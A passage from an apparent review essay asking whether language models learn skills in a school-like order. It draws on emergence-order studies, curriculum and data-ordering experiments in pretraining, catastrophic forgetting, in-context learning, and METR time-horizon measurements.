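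This is good evidence that a model's internal representation of a task is related to how it learns the task, but it does not show that learning component tasks causes a model to learn composite ones. When Liu and colleagues based the predictions on simple tasks only, the average error over the nine models rose from about 11 percentage points to 24. Other composite tasks were apparently the best predictors of a given composite. Also, almost any two curves that rise during training will have similar shapes, so a high R² is less impressive here than elsewhere. The method needs some correct answers to compute a fingerprint, so it would be hard to use for a skill that a model does not yet have.

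### Mathematics in roughly the school order

Schools don't teach Liu and colleagues' composites, such as writing French words backwards. Ai2's *Watching an LLM learn math skills* (2025) describes a project that allows a direct comparison with schools. Ai2 is the research institute that develops the Olmo models and publishes their checkpoints. Stanford researchers Shubhra Mishra, Gabriel Poesia and Noah Goodman created the MathCAMPS test from the Common Core, a set of standards that many American schools follow. It has thousands of questions on 44 skills, from comparing numbers up to ten in kindergarten to solving pairs of equations in grade 8.

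Checkpoints of Olmo and other open models answered these questions. Before each one, the model saw two solved problems that showed how to set out an answer. The skills emerged in an order that correlated with the school order, with simple arithmetic before algebra, although the training data was jumbled.

This counts against the strongest version of the argument about mixed data, in which the school order comes entirely from the timetable. But it fits the weaker version, in which the order also reflects the skills themselves. Many skills in the syllabus contain earlier ones, and later grades tend to have longer problems, which leave more room for error. A correlation across all 44 skills does not show whether models follow the school order for the pairs that matter most here, where schools teach one skill first although the other neither contains it nor is harder.

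The results for individual skills include several departures from the syllabus:

- In grade 2, models did better at adding up to four two-digit numbers than at word problems with easier sums. The wording seems to have been harder for them than the arithmetic.
- In grade 7, they learned to calculate with decimals earlier and faster than with fractions, which some models never learned. The sum 0.31 + 0.46 looks much like 31 + 46, whereas 1/2 + 1/3 requires a common denominator.
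- Some models learned to multiply and divide fractions relatively quickly. Schools usually start with adding fractions, but multiplying them takes fewer steps.

Average accuracy did not always fall as the grade rose. In a table of results for finished models from 2024, it was higher for grade 6 than for grade 5, so a grade is only a rough measure of how hard a skill is for a model. The researchers suggest that the way software splits numbers into tokens, which has no equivalent for pupils, may also help explain why decimals are easier than fractions for models.

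A model could pass the test without having mastered the skill. Ai2 reports that even strong models sometimes failed when the researchers changed one number in a problem and asked for a new solution. If a skill counted as emerged only when the model also answered such follow-up questions correctly, some skills would probably emerge later, and the order might change.

### Whether one skill waits for another

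An order of emergence times does not show whether learning is sequential or parallel. The invented figures below show how accuracy on an easy skill and a hard one might change during training, with two possible curves for the hard skill:

| Training steps | Easy skill | Hard skill, parallel | Hard skill, sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 39% | 12% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 22% | 0% |
| 20,000 | 86% | 39% | 0% |
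| 28,000 | 94% | 50% | 50% |

In both cases, the hard skill reaches 50 per cent after 28,000 steps, long after the easy one. A researcher who recorded only the first checkpoint at which each skill reached 50 per cent could not tell the two cases apart.

Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, drew this distinction and tested it on language models. They trained 48 copies of GPT-2, a small model by current standards, on 181 megabytes of Wikipedia text. The copies differed only in their random starting parameters and data order. Every 100 training steps, they tested each copy on 96 probes of grammar and meaning. Each probe consisted of pairs of sentences, one correct and one incorrect. A model passed a pair if it gave the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

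All 48 models ended up above that level on 64 of the probes. To compare the order of learning, Evanson and colleagues used a relative threshold, counting a probe as learned once a model reached 90 per cent of its own final accuracy on it. The average correlation between two models' orders was 0.743, well above the 0.50 to 0.53 that Liu and colleagues found with relative thresholds. Closer agreement is expected, though, because these 48 models shared a design and a corpus.

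The threshold, 90 per cent of a model's final score, can be too low on probes where guessing scores 50 per cent. A model that finishes at 55 per cent has to reach only 49.5 per cent, which it can do by guessing. Some of the earliest skills in the ranking could therefore be ones that the models barely learned.

The learning curves suggested that the skills were learned in parallel. Evanson and colleagues sorted the probes into early, middle and late groups, and found that 95 per cent of them were already improving within the first 300 steps. The late group improved more slowly, but it began improving before the early group had finished. This is the clearest evidence from language models against a strict sequence, in which harder skills start to improve only after easier ones have been learned.

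However, a model's score on a probe can rise without the model learning the skill the probe is meant to test. In "The dog near the tree barks", a model could choose the singular verb "barks" because it has identified "dog" as the subject, or because the nearest noun, "tree", is also singular. Only the first method works in "The dog near the trees barks". Evanson and colleagues scored sentences like this second one separately, and in the hardest structure they tested, the models never did better than chance on them. A shortcut therefore seems to explain the models' success on the easier sentences. The models also tended to choose plural verbs early in training, which raised their accuracy on some sentences and lowered it on others.

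Early improvement on a difficult test may come from shortcuts that happen to give the right answer, while the real skill develops later or not at all. So skills may be learned in sequence even if their scores rise together. Scores that rise one after another can also mislead, because a test that requires an exact answer can stay at zero while the model improves. Finding out whether a skill starts late requires a measure that detects partial progress and questions that the model can't answer by a shortcut.

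### Models and children on three kinds of sentence

The comparison with children in the same study needs similar caution. Evanson and colleagues used an earlier study of 54 Hebrew-speaking children aged from 18 months to just under six years. Its authors had organized the development of sentence structure into three stages. Evanson and colleagues chose one structure from each stage and matched it with a probe for the models:

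| Stage | What children had to produce | What models had to get right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simple sentences with a subject and a verb | Agreement in simple sentences |
| 2 | Questions with words such as "what" or "who" | Agreement in questions |
| 3 | Relative clauses, as in "The boy that I saw sang" | Agreement across a relative clause |

Of the 48 models, 46 learned the three probed skills in the children's order. There are six possible orders, so only about 8 models would have matched if each had followed a random one. Luck is therefore very unlikely to explain the match. But all 48 models shared a design and a training corpus, so the result is closer to one well-replicated observation than to 46 independent ones.

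In this comparison, the models needed only 55 per cent on a probe for it to count as learned. On sentences where the nearest noun gives the wrong answer, they barely reached chance in questions and did not exceed it in the third stage. So the models learned to pass the three tests in the children's order, but they had not learned all three structures. A larger version of GPT-2, trained on 40 gigabytes of text, scored above 75 per cent on these sentences, so the failure reflects the smaller models' training more than a general limit of language models.

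The tests for children and models also measured different things. A child counted as having learned a structure if it appeared in a recording of the child's speech at home, which contained 151 utterances on average. A child who understood relative clauses but had no reason to use one during the recording would count as not having learned them. The models only had to rank one written sentence above another. The children weren't following a school timetable, so the match suggests that something other than teaching can produce a shared order, though it doesn't identify the cause.

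### Frequency as a rival explanation

One possible explanation for the order is how often each pattern appears. Evanson and colleagues point out that simple sentences are both more frequent and less complex than nested ones, so their study cannot separate the two explanations. Liu and colleagues' results have the same problem. In ordinary text, "running" is much more common than "RUNNING", so a model that learned common forms first would produce the same order as one that built "RUNNING" from "running".

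The frequency of skills in the training data could alone produce some of the school order in MathCAMPS, even when the data is shuffled. Most pretraining text was written by people who learned both arithmetic and algebra at school. They still add numbers in recipes, receipts and news reports, but many stopped solving equations when they left school. The corpus also contains worksheets and textbooks written for particular grades. Both kinds of text may make elementary skills more common in the data. The quanta hypothesis predicts that skills will be learned in order of frequency even if they don't depend on one another.

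Frequency certainly has a strong influence on which words a model predicts. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, analysed more than 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Some of the models were transformers and others used the Mamba or RWKV designs, and they came from two different training corpora. The researchers measured the probability that each checkpoint gave to over 110,000 tokens of English text. Three simple quantities explained up to 98 per cent of the variation in these probabilities from word to word:

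- how common the word is
- how often it follows the few words immediately before it
- how close its meaning is to that of the surrounding text

The second quantity is n-gram probability, where an n-gram is a run of n words. After "salt and", a model that used only how common each word is would predict "the". A model that also used the previous word, "and", would still have many plausible next words. Only a model that used the previous two words would give "pepper" a high probability. Michaelov and colleagues found that, in every model they studied, predictions followed n-gram probabilities too closely during training, first for short n-grams and then for progressively longer ones.

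This order is consistent, needs no teacher and does not depend on the design of the network. Liu and colleagues cite it as an example of simplicity bias, because networks learn short patterns before long ones. It is an equally good example of the effect of frequency, because longer patterns are at least as rare as their parts, as well as more complex. "Salt and pepper", for example, can't appear more often than "and pepper", because every copy of the longer phrase contains the shorter one.

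The 98 per cent figure is a maximum for word-by-word predictions in ordinary English, where most words are fairly easy to predict from context. It does not show that frequency explains 98 per cent of what a model can do. The answer to an arithmetic problem may be a single token in a long passage, so a model could get every such answer wrong without much effect on the total. These results therefore leave open how a model learns to add.

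Frequency may not fully explain when models learn a skill. Evanson and colleagues cite research by Weber and others, who found that models learned rarer grammatical patterns later in training but from fewer examples. If every pattern took a fixed number of examples to learn, rare patterns would take longer but would need just as many. The smaller number suggests that something the model had learned earlier made the rare patterns easier to learn, which would be facilitation. The finding does not show which earlier skill helped, or whether that skill was a component of the new one.

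Pairs of skills in which the harder one is more common would help separate the effects of frequency from those of dependence. Such pairs may be hard to find in ordinary text, where the parts of a skill usually appear at least as often as the whole. Researchers can create them by changing how much of each skill the training data contains, or when it appears, and retraining the model.

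## Experiments that change the order of the training data

Checkpoints show the order in which a model learned its skills, but not whether a different order of training text would have changed it. To test this, researchers train copies of a model on the same text in different orders. So far, sorting the text from easy to hard has usually brought gains of a few per cent or none, and shuffling it has not done obvious harm. Both effects should be large if models needed lessons in sequence, as pupils do. Where sorting has brought larger gains, something other than the easy-to-hard direction may explain them.

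### What sorting and shuffling should do

Shuffling the training data can do little harm even when one skill is a strict prerequisite for learning another. Suppose a model learns nothing from algebra samples until it can add, and it learns to add in the first 5 per cent of its training. With shuffled data, only about 5 per cent of the algebra samples come too early to be useful. Putting all the addition samples first would make those useful too, which is a small gain, but the model would learn nothing from the algebra samples if all of them came first.

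Hard-to-easy order tests more clearly than easy-to-hard order whether later skills depend on earlier ones. Strong dependence would predict a small benefit from easy-to-hard order, but that benefit could have many other causes. If the later skills need the earlier ones, reversing the order should severely impair learning. The theorem on mixed difficulties is consistent with this reasoning, because its network gained nothing from hard questions at first but kept receiving new ones.

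All of this assumes that the sorting puts component skills before composite ones. Ordinary text isn't labeled by skill, so most experimenters sort it by something a program can measure, such as sentence length or word rarity. Their results are therefore about the difficulty of text, which is only loosely related to the difficulty of skills.

### How mixed real training is

Developers don't shuffle their training data as thoroughly as the argument about mixed data suggests. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (Elgaar and Amiri, 2026) gives three examples. The developers of Llama 3 changed its mixture of sources during the run. OLMo 2 had a long first stage and then a shorter "mid-training" stage with a larger share of high-quality sources. Olmo 3 added a third stage for long contexts.

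These stages are a weak kind of curriculum because the model has already read plenty of difficult mathematics in the main phase.

The case for practising individual steps before whole problems is stronger for reinforcement learning, which usually comes after these stages, than for pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, and training makes the attempts that earned a reward more likely. If every attempt at a problem fails, the model learns nothing from it. A model that gets each step right 60 per cent of the time, with independent errors, will solve a five-step problem at least once in eight attempts about 48 per cent of the time. For a ten-step problem, the figure is about 5 per cent.

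### Sorting text by its words

Elgaar and Amiri ran the longest of the experiments described here. They trained Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, an open collection of text that includes web pages, computer code and medical abstracts. Each model read the same samples once, either in random order or sorted by one of three scores:

| Score | What it measures | What tended to come first |
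|---|---|---|
| Age of acquisition | Average age at which people learn the words | Conversation, code, tables of numbers |
| Word frequency | How common the words are on average | Code, web addresses, specialized text |
| Verb variation | Different verbs divided by the square root of all verbs | Markup, lists, code |

A sample that uses 10 different verbs a total of 25 times has a verb variation of 10/√25, or 2. If all 25 verbs are different, it is 5. For a model with a billion parameters, Elgaar and Amiri had the resources to test only random order and ordering by verb variation.

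None of these orders closely resembles a school's. The frequency curriculum began with the rarest words, because trained models predicted text with rare words more easily. All three scores correlated with the models' loss, at 0.62 to 0.76 on average, so "easy" here means easy to predict. Code is easy in this sense because it is repetitive. The scoring software also gave zero to some words missing from its dictionaries, so a page of code could receive an age of acquisition of zero.

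The curricula had mixed effects on grammar. The table gives final accuracy on two tests in which a model chooses the correct sentence of a pair, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The first test covers question words, as in "I know what Ann bought" against "I know what Ann bought the vase". The second covers where phrases such as "at least" and "at most" can appear.

| Test and training order | 14M | 31M | 70M | 160M | 410M |
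|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question words, random | 42.4 | 55.5 | 63.9 | 75.0 | 83.7 |
| Question words, verb variation | 54.6 | 74.2 | 77.5 | 76.2 | 82.2 |
| Question words, age of acquisition | 53.1 | 61.9 | 70.1 | 77.8 | 83.7 |
| "At least", random | 61.9 | 63.1 | 75.5 | 95.3 | 85.6 |
| "At least", verb variation | 31.4 | 47.4 | 71.5 | 77.6 | 86.6 |
| "At least", age of acquisition | 26.3 | 75.1 | 65.6 | 87.6 | 81.7 |

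Sorting by verb variation raised scores on question words by 12 to 19 points over random order in the three smallest models. The advantage was about one point at 160 million parameters and disappeared at 410 million. The same curriculum did worse than random order on "at least" in every model except the largest. Sorting by age of acquisition, the score closest to the order in which children meet words, gave no consistent advantage across the grammar tests. Some of the differences are probably noise, since the random-order model with 160 million parameters beat the one with 410 million by almost ten points on "at least".

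Sorting also made training steadier in small models. Elgaar and Amiri measured how noisy the gradients were with the ratio

B = tr(Σ) / ‖G‖²

where G is the true average gradient and tr(Σ) is the total variance of the gradients computed from individual samples. A high value means that random variation swamps the direction in which the model should move. Random order tended to give higher values in models of up to 70 million parameters. In models of up to 160 million, random order also led to a late deterioration of the output layer, which has too few dimensions in a small model to represent all the predictions that language requires. The sorted runs largely avoided this. At 410 million parameters the difference had nearly disappeared, and it was small at a billion too. An effect that depends on a cramped output layer has little to do with whether one skill prepares a model for another.

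To see whether sorting changed the course of learning, Elgaar and Amiri fitted a hidden Markov model to the 14-million-parameter runs. This statistical method represents a run as a sequence of a few hidden states and infers the state at each checkpoint from measurements, here 14 properties of the model's weights. With five states, runs with all four text orders went through the states in the same sequence and differed mainly in how long they stayed in each. This is some evidence that the course of training does not depend on the order of the text. But the states describe the model's weights rather than its skills, so two runs could pass through the same states while learning addition and algebra in opposite orders.

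### When difficulty and source change together

Elgaar and Amiri also ran the more revealing test of reversing the order, but only for verb variation and only in the model with 31 million parameters. The reversal lowered the model's average accuracy on eight benchmarks for most of the run and removed the curriculum's advantage late in training. The direction of the order therefore mattered, but reversing it did not cause the collapse that strict dependence would predict.

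The sort direction also determines which kind of text the model trains on last. Markup and code typically have low verb variation, so the reversed run ended on text quite unlike the benchmarks' English questions. That alone might have lowered its scores.

All three curricula change the mix of sources as well as the difficulty of the text during training. Sorting by word frequency put easier text first, but it also put more text from GitHub, a site for sharing code, near the start, more medical abstracts near the middle and more general web pages near the end. Elgaar and Amiri say that they cannot separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of source. They suggest sorting within each source, so that every stage of training has the same share of code, medicine and web text.

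### Separating order from selection

A curriculum can also act as a filter. If a run sorted from easy to hard does best after 70% of the data and researchers report that checkpoint, the reported model was never trained on the hardest 30%, some of which may be junk, whereas a shuffled run would include any such junk from the start.

Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Random Sampling*, tested whether sorting training data by difficulty helps because of the order or because it filters the data. They trained more than 200 models, most with half a billion parameters and 10 billion tokens of English web text. Their six measures of difficulty included readability, variety of vocabulary, length and compressibility. In three cases where a sorted run had peaked early, they shuffled the data the model had read up to its peak and trained a new model on it. The new models did better than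 ones trained on a random selection, so filtering was part of the benefit, but they did worse than the sorted runs, so order also contributed.

Changing the order of the data helped modestly. Sorting strictly by five of the six measures beat random order for roughly the first 4 billion tokens, after which the gap narrowed. Sorting by variety of vocabulary gave a best score 1.8 per cent above the baseline's. The successful curricula generally reached the baseline's best score in 18 to 45 per cent fewer steps.

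The most reliable method was to use the curriculum only as a warm-up. The model read 10 billion sorted tokens and then 10 billion shuffled ones, and finished up to 3.5 per cent ahead of a model that read only shuffled data. When Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues extended one such run to 100 billion tokens, a lead of about 3 per cent remained. A model with 3 billion parameters gained 2 per cent. These results favour curricula more than Elgaar and Amiri's, in which the benefits faded before models reached half a billion parameters. The two studies used different text, scores and benchmarks, and the web text used by Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues was already cleaned and more uniform than the Pile, which Elgaar and Amiri used.

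We can learn little about particular skills from these gains. The benchmarks cover common sense, reading and general knowledge, and small models do badly on them. One half-billion-parameter model trained on 10 billion tokens scored 49 per cent on a test with two options per question and 19 per cent on a science test that usually has four, no better than guessing on either. A 3 per cent rise in the average over such tests does not by itself show that the model learned anything in a different order, or that easy text prepared it for hard text.

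### When either direction works

The largest gains come from Schoenegger, Thoma and colleagues (2025), in *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data*. They suspected that curricula had disappointed because people had chosen the measures of difficulty, so they took theirs from a model instead. They first trained a model in random order and saved ten checkpoints. At each checkpoint they compared the gradient from every document with the average gradient over the training data:

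influence of z = ∇ℓ(z) · average of ∇ℓ(z′)

Here ℓ is the loss and z′ stands for each document in turn. The researchers rescaled the gradients so that long documents would not dominate. The score is high for a typical document, because a parameter change that helps with it also helps with most others. The score is near zero if the document changes the parameters in an unrelated direction, and negative if learning from it would make the model worse at the rest.

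They then trained new models on collections of 10 million words, making about ten passes through the data for each model. Some were Llama models, which predict the next word, and others were RoBERTa models, which fill in missing words. The best curricula beat random order by over 10 percentage points for RoBERTa and by over 4 for Llama.

These results are poor evidence for an easy-to-hard sequence, however, because neither direction was reliably better. Llama's largest gain, 4.6 points, came from putting the least typical documents first, but putting the most typical first brought a gain of 4.3 points on a different collection. RoBERTa's largest gain, 12.4 points, came from a method that dropped the less typical half of the documents and shuffled the rest, so it filtered the data without using a curriculum. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that sorting may have helped by placing similar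 documents in the same batch. RoBERTa's baseline was also weak, which left a lot of room for improvement. On the collection with the largest gains, it scored only 46.6 per cent in random order, against 54.1 per cent for Llama.

The study also tried a schedule based on human development, which started with speech addressed to children and moved through conversation and film subtitles to simple encyclopedia articles and books. This schedule raised RoBERTa's score by almost 12 points on the same collection. Overall, however, schedules that moved from one kind of material to the next did worse than those that covered the whole collection in every pass. Two such schedules, which ordered the material by influence score, left some Llama models 3 to 5 points below random order.

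Using text from a single source partly separates the effect of difficulty from the effect of text type. In *On the impact of pretraining data ordering* (2026), Dini, Domenichelli and colleagues trained models with about 65 million parameters on 10 million sentences from the Italian Wikipedia. They sorted the sentences by length and by two readability scores, in both directions, and compared the results with 30 random-order runs for each of two model designs, which show how much results vary by chance. Ordering did not consistently improve performance. In the GPT-2-style models, easy-to-hard order changed little, while hard-to-easy order had larger effects. This asymmetry is what we would expect if learning harder text depended on learning easier text first, but it could also arise because the hard-to-easy runs end on very short and simple sentences.

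Dini and colleagues also tested what grammatical information they could read out of the models' internal states during training. They concluded that early improvements reflected which sentences a model had seen so far rather than faster learning. Sorting by length cut the average training time of the GPT-2-style models from 6 hours 21 minutes to 4 hours 27 minutes, but this was because a batch of sentences of equal length needs no padding, so the saving is not evidence of faster learning either.

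### Why neural networks forget sorted lessons

When a network trains for a long time on one kind of example and then on another, the later training tends to overwrite what it learned from the first, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. This may offset any benefit of sorting the data so that easy material comes first.

*Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2024) demonstrated this with a small sorting task. Each item had two features, comparable to the length and angle of a line, with eight values each. The network had to learn to sort 32 items into categories A and B. In the blocked condition, it saw all the items of one category and then all those of the other. In the interleaved condition, it saw the items in random order.

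The network did better with interleaving. During a block of A items, it can quickly lower the loss by answering "A" to every item. When the B block starts, every update favors answering "B", and accuracy on A collapses. With interleaved items, the updates toward "A" and "B" roughly cancel, so the network can lower the loss further only by using the differences between the items. The result was the same whether one feature decided the category, which a person could state as a simple rule, or both features did.

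A sorted pretraining run presents the data in a long series of blocks. If sums for six-year-olds appear only in the first week of training, the model gets no correction when it starts to forget them in the following months. Forgetting might therefore explain why a sorted warm-up followed by shuffled data worked so well in the experiments by Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues, and why schedules that dropped earlier material did badly in the experiments with 10 million words. Neither team tested this explanation.

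People also forget, but less drastically. According to Russin and colleagues, earlier experiments found that people learn categories better in blocks when a simple rule separates them, and better from a random mixture when there is no such rule. They suggest that forgetting may contribute to the advantage of random mixing in people too, although the way the brain stores separate memories reduces the forgetting. So even for people, grouping easy or related material in one block is not always best.

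### Learning from the prompt and the role of working memory

A language model can also learn from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters, which is called in-context learning. If a prompt contains "strawberry: red" and "banana: yellow", the model can pick up the pattern and continue "plum" with "purple". This learning takes place in the model's temporary internal activity and leaves no trace once the prompt is gone, so it is more like working memory than study.

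Russin and colleagues found that order can have the opposite effect. They used a task from an experiment on people, in which each coloured animal has a place on a five-by-five grid. For example, the colour might decide the column and the animal the row. The learner sees 9 of the 25 combinations, one full row and one full column, and has to work out the other 16. Someone who knows that blue animals are in column 3 and alligators are in row 2 can place a blue alligator without having seen that combination.

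People did better in the original experiment when the row and the column came in separate blocks. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, two older language models, also did better with blocks than with a random order when the nine examples came in a prompt, and they placed most of the new combinations correctly. When the researchers rotated the grid by 45 degrees, so that colour and animal each affected both coordinates, the models did much worse.

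The two language models did better with blocks even though all nine examples stayed available to them until they answered. Orderly material can therefore help even when memory is not constrained, which complicates the premise that people benefit from orderly lessons because of limited working memory.

Russin and colleagues trace the preference for blocks to training data. They trained small networks on many short tasks of this kind so that the networks could learn from examples in a prompt, and found that the mixture of training tasks determined whether grouping related examples into blocks helped. For GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, they only speculate that human writing tends to put related examples together, which would make a model trained on it learn better from blocks. They think the human preference probably depends partly on the structure of the brain, and that this may shape the text people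 write.

Shuffling a corpus may not remove every trace of human teaching, because it mixes the samples but keeps the order within each one. A model may learn from textbook pages that related examples follow one another, which could affect how it uses a prompt. This gives no reason to expect the model to learn addition before algebra in pretraining, where it learns through parameter updates and interleaving works better than grouping related examples.

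The same networks could also use both kinds of learning at once. When a simple rule existed and the examples came in blocks, a network solved the task from the prompt almost immediately, made few errors, and its parameters hardly changed. When there was no simple rule, it made more errors, these errors changed its parameters, and blocks again caused forgetting. One network reproduced both patterns found in people. Blocks can help a learner find a rule quickly, even though the learner retains less in long-term memory.

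### Showing a model combinations from the start

A strict easy-to-hard order would also delay composite tasks until late in training, and a small experiment on curves suggests that this delay is a disadvantage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained two small models to continue a curve from points given in the prompt. Both models trained on four simple waves (sin x, cos x, sin 2x and cos 2x). The first also trained on a fifth simple wave, and the second on a weighted sum of sin x and sin 2x.

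Both models became very accurate on the simple waves. They were then tested on a combination of all four, which neither had seen. After 31 to 40 points, the first model's average squared error was 0.184, about half the error of random guessing, and the second model's was 0.0007. Learning the simple waves had given the first model little ability to combine them, but the second model's practice on a single combination carried over to others. Compared with mixed data, which includes combinations from the first batch, a curriculum that saved them all for its last stage would delay this benefit.

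### Whether a different start changes the order of emergence

Most of these experiments measured how well models learned but not which skills they learned first. *Logic Before Language* (Cheng, Aletras and Valentino, August 2026) measured both in a model trained on formal logic before any ordinary text. The model, which had 254 million parameters, first trained on about 2.6 billion tokens of derivations built from 247 rules, such as the rule that "if P then Q" and "P" together give "Q". The researchers then discarded the parts of the model tied to logical symbols, kept the rest, and trained it on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. Other copies of the model started with sequences of matching brackets, with simple procedures such as sorting a list, or with no preparation.

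On 17 tasks from the Implicit Curriculum suite, the model that began with logic reached an average accuracy of 80 per cent with 36 billion fewer tokens of text than the unprepared model, and finished at 87.4 per cent against 77.3. Logic therefore seems to have facilitated later learning, even though forming plurals or finding whom a pronoun refers to involves no formal deduction. A subject can apparently be a prerequisite in this sense even though no school would teach it first.

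The order in which skills emerged changed much less than the speed. The rank correlation between the orders in the logic-first model and the unprepared model was 0.80, about the average that Liu and colleagues found between ordinary models of different families. Across all six pairs of starting conditions, the lowest correlation was 0.56, between the brackets-first and logic-first models, and the highest was 0.90, between the procedures-first and logic-first models. These results suggest that an unusual start can make skills emerge earlier without greatly changing their order.

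The evidence is thin, however. Each correlation covers only 10 to 15 tasks, and with 14 tasks a measured value of 0.80 is compatible with a true value from about 0.5 to 0.9. Cheng and colleagues trained only one model per condition for the full run, so they couldn't measure how much results vary between random seeds. They also kept only tasks that at least one of the prepared models learned to 80 per cent accuracy. Two of the tests have only six questions, and the test of whether a model can ignore irrelevant text has only one, so a single lucky answer can determine its emergence time.

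## Whether tasks that are hard for people are hard for trained models

Most developers release only the finished model, so outside researchers cannot test earlier checkpoints of the most capable systems. Testing a finished model shows which tasks it passes and fails, but not which it learned first. A model that can both add and solve equations could have learned either skill first, or both together. Comparing finished models with people can therefore test only whether learners who pass the easier task are more likely to pass the harder one, which is the predictive meaning of "prerequisite".

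Most of the available studies test a looser relationship than prerequisite order. They rank tasks by how hard people find them and check whether models do worse on the harder ones, even if the tasks are unrelated. Models usually do when the tasks span a wide range of difficulty. The agreement is much weaker among tasks of similar difficulty, and it is little help in predicting which of two particular tasks will be harder for a model.

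### Human completion time as a predictor

METR, a research organization that tests AI agents, measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, used 170 tasks, mostly in software. They ranged from picking out a certain type of file, which takes a few seconds, to projects of about 30 hours. The researchers timed professionals on most of the tasks, ran 13 models on them and fitted a curve to each model's results:

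P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent.

Human time predicted the models' success well overall, with its logarithm explaining about 83 per cent of the variation in the tasks' average success rates. That is a correlation of 0.91 in size, whereas the results of two models correlated with each other at only 0.73 on average. The comparison favours human time, because averaging over all the models smooths out each one's peculiarities. The longest task also took people roughly 100,000 times as long as the shortest, and almost any sensible measure of difficulty would separate tasks that far apart. After the researchers allowed for human time, the models' results still correlated with each other at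 0.40, so some tasks are hard for models for reasons that human time does not capture.

A later paper, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), found that human time predicts difficulty for models much less well among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian used METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models, and fitted a curve instead of a straight line to the relationship between human time and difficulty for models. The curve was nearly flat over that range, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes is, on average, barely harder for a model than one that takes 3 minutes. Human time may also predict difficulty less well outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding of a low correlation on video-understanding tasks, and a 2026 study that found human time a poor predictor on a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

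The available tasks limit how well the most capable models can be measured. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which last added a model in May 2026, warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

Tasks that take people about the same time can also differ greatly in difficulty for a single model. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If task length doesn't affect success within that range, GPT-5 will always fail the shorter task and always pass the longer one in about one in nine pairs.

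Repeated runs can show how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty for a model. If a model had a 50 per cent chance on every two-hour task, it would succeed twice on 25 per cent of them. If it always passed half of them and always failed the other half, it would succeed twice on 50 per cent. GPT-5's results give about 42 per cent, assuming it had a 50 per cent chance on each task with mixed results.

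*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) tests a popular reading of METR's curve, that an agent's risk of failure per minute stays constant or falls as a task goes on. If the risk were constant, two successes on one-hour tasks should be as likely as one success on a two-hour task. For five leading models in METR's older data, two successes on the shorter tasks were more common than one success on a task twice as long. The risk may rise during a task, or human time may be only a loose measure of difficulty for models. Zhao concludes that only experiments with the same task at several lengths could distinguish these explanations. The result also depends on several assumptions that cannot be tested with the data, and in METR's newer data it depends on how the human times were obtained.

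### Why long tasks are hard for both

Longer tasks leave more room for error, as with the pupil's five-step equations, so they can be harder for people and models alike without requiring any new skill. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to time horizons. If a task has n steps and each has an independent chance ε of going wrong, the chance q of completing it is:

q = (1 − ε)ⁿ

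A model that makes errors on 1 per cent of steps has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. Halving the error rate doubles the number of steps to 138. A model's time horizon could therefore grow quickly because it makes fewer mistakes, even if it learns nothing new.

Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, tested a similar model on 50 problems from a website for computational mathematics. They measured human time as an average of the five fastest solvers' times for each problem. In this model, the chance of success falls by the same proportion with each extra hour of human time. For GPT-5.4, it halved about every four hours, so the fitted curve predicts 50 per cent on a four-hour problem and 25 per cent on an eight-hour one. Across 22 model configurations, the median R² was 0.92.

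That figure overstates how well human time predicts success on an individual problem. For each configuration, the researchers sorted the problems by human time, divided them into six groups and fitted the curve to the group averages, which hide most of the differences between the eight or so problems in each group. Holmes and Schmitt also point out that these problems usually depend on finding a single mathematical idea, which does not fit the assumption of many small steps with a constant risk of error.

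Models also tend to fail more often on tasks with more steps. *InteractiveWorld* (2026) measured length by the number of actions in a reference solution and tested eight models on 120 tasks from six families. Success fell with length in 45 of the 48 combinations of model and family. This association may not be causal, since longer tasks may also be harder in other ways.

The closest evidence for a real prerequisite comes from MATH², an earlier benchmark that Holmes and Schmitt describe. Its problems combine skills from an existing mathematics test, and a model's success rate on them was roughly the product of its success rates on the separate skills. A model that succeeds 80 per cent of the time on one skill and 70 per cent on another would solve about 56 per cent of problems that need both. Containment predicts this pattern, in which composite tasks are harder than their components.

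To find what makes tasks hard apart from length, Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the task involves a novel situation, a limited resource or real-time coordination. Each additional kind lowered success by roughly 8 per cent compared with what the task's length predicted. The scores explained about a quarter of the variation that remained after allowing for length. They begin to describe what tasks require, but they do not list the skills each task needs. Testing prerequisites would require such a list, along with a separate test of every skill on it.

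### Exam questions that students find hard

Exams provide better data on human difficulty, because many students answer the same questions. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 models with students on four exams. When the models estimated how hard each question was for students, their estimates correlated with the real difficulty at only 0.28 on average, and they tended to agree more with one another than with the students. GPT-5 scored 0.34, lower than the older GPT-4.1 at 0.44. But a model could misjudge which questions students find hard and still find the same questions hard itself, so these estimates are weak evidence of which questions the models can answer.

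The researchers also had the models take the exams, which is a more direct test. They called a question hard if it was in the hardest third for students and easy if it was in the easiest third:

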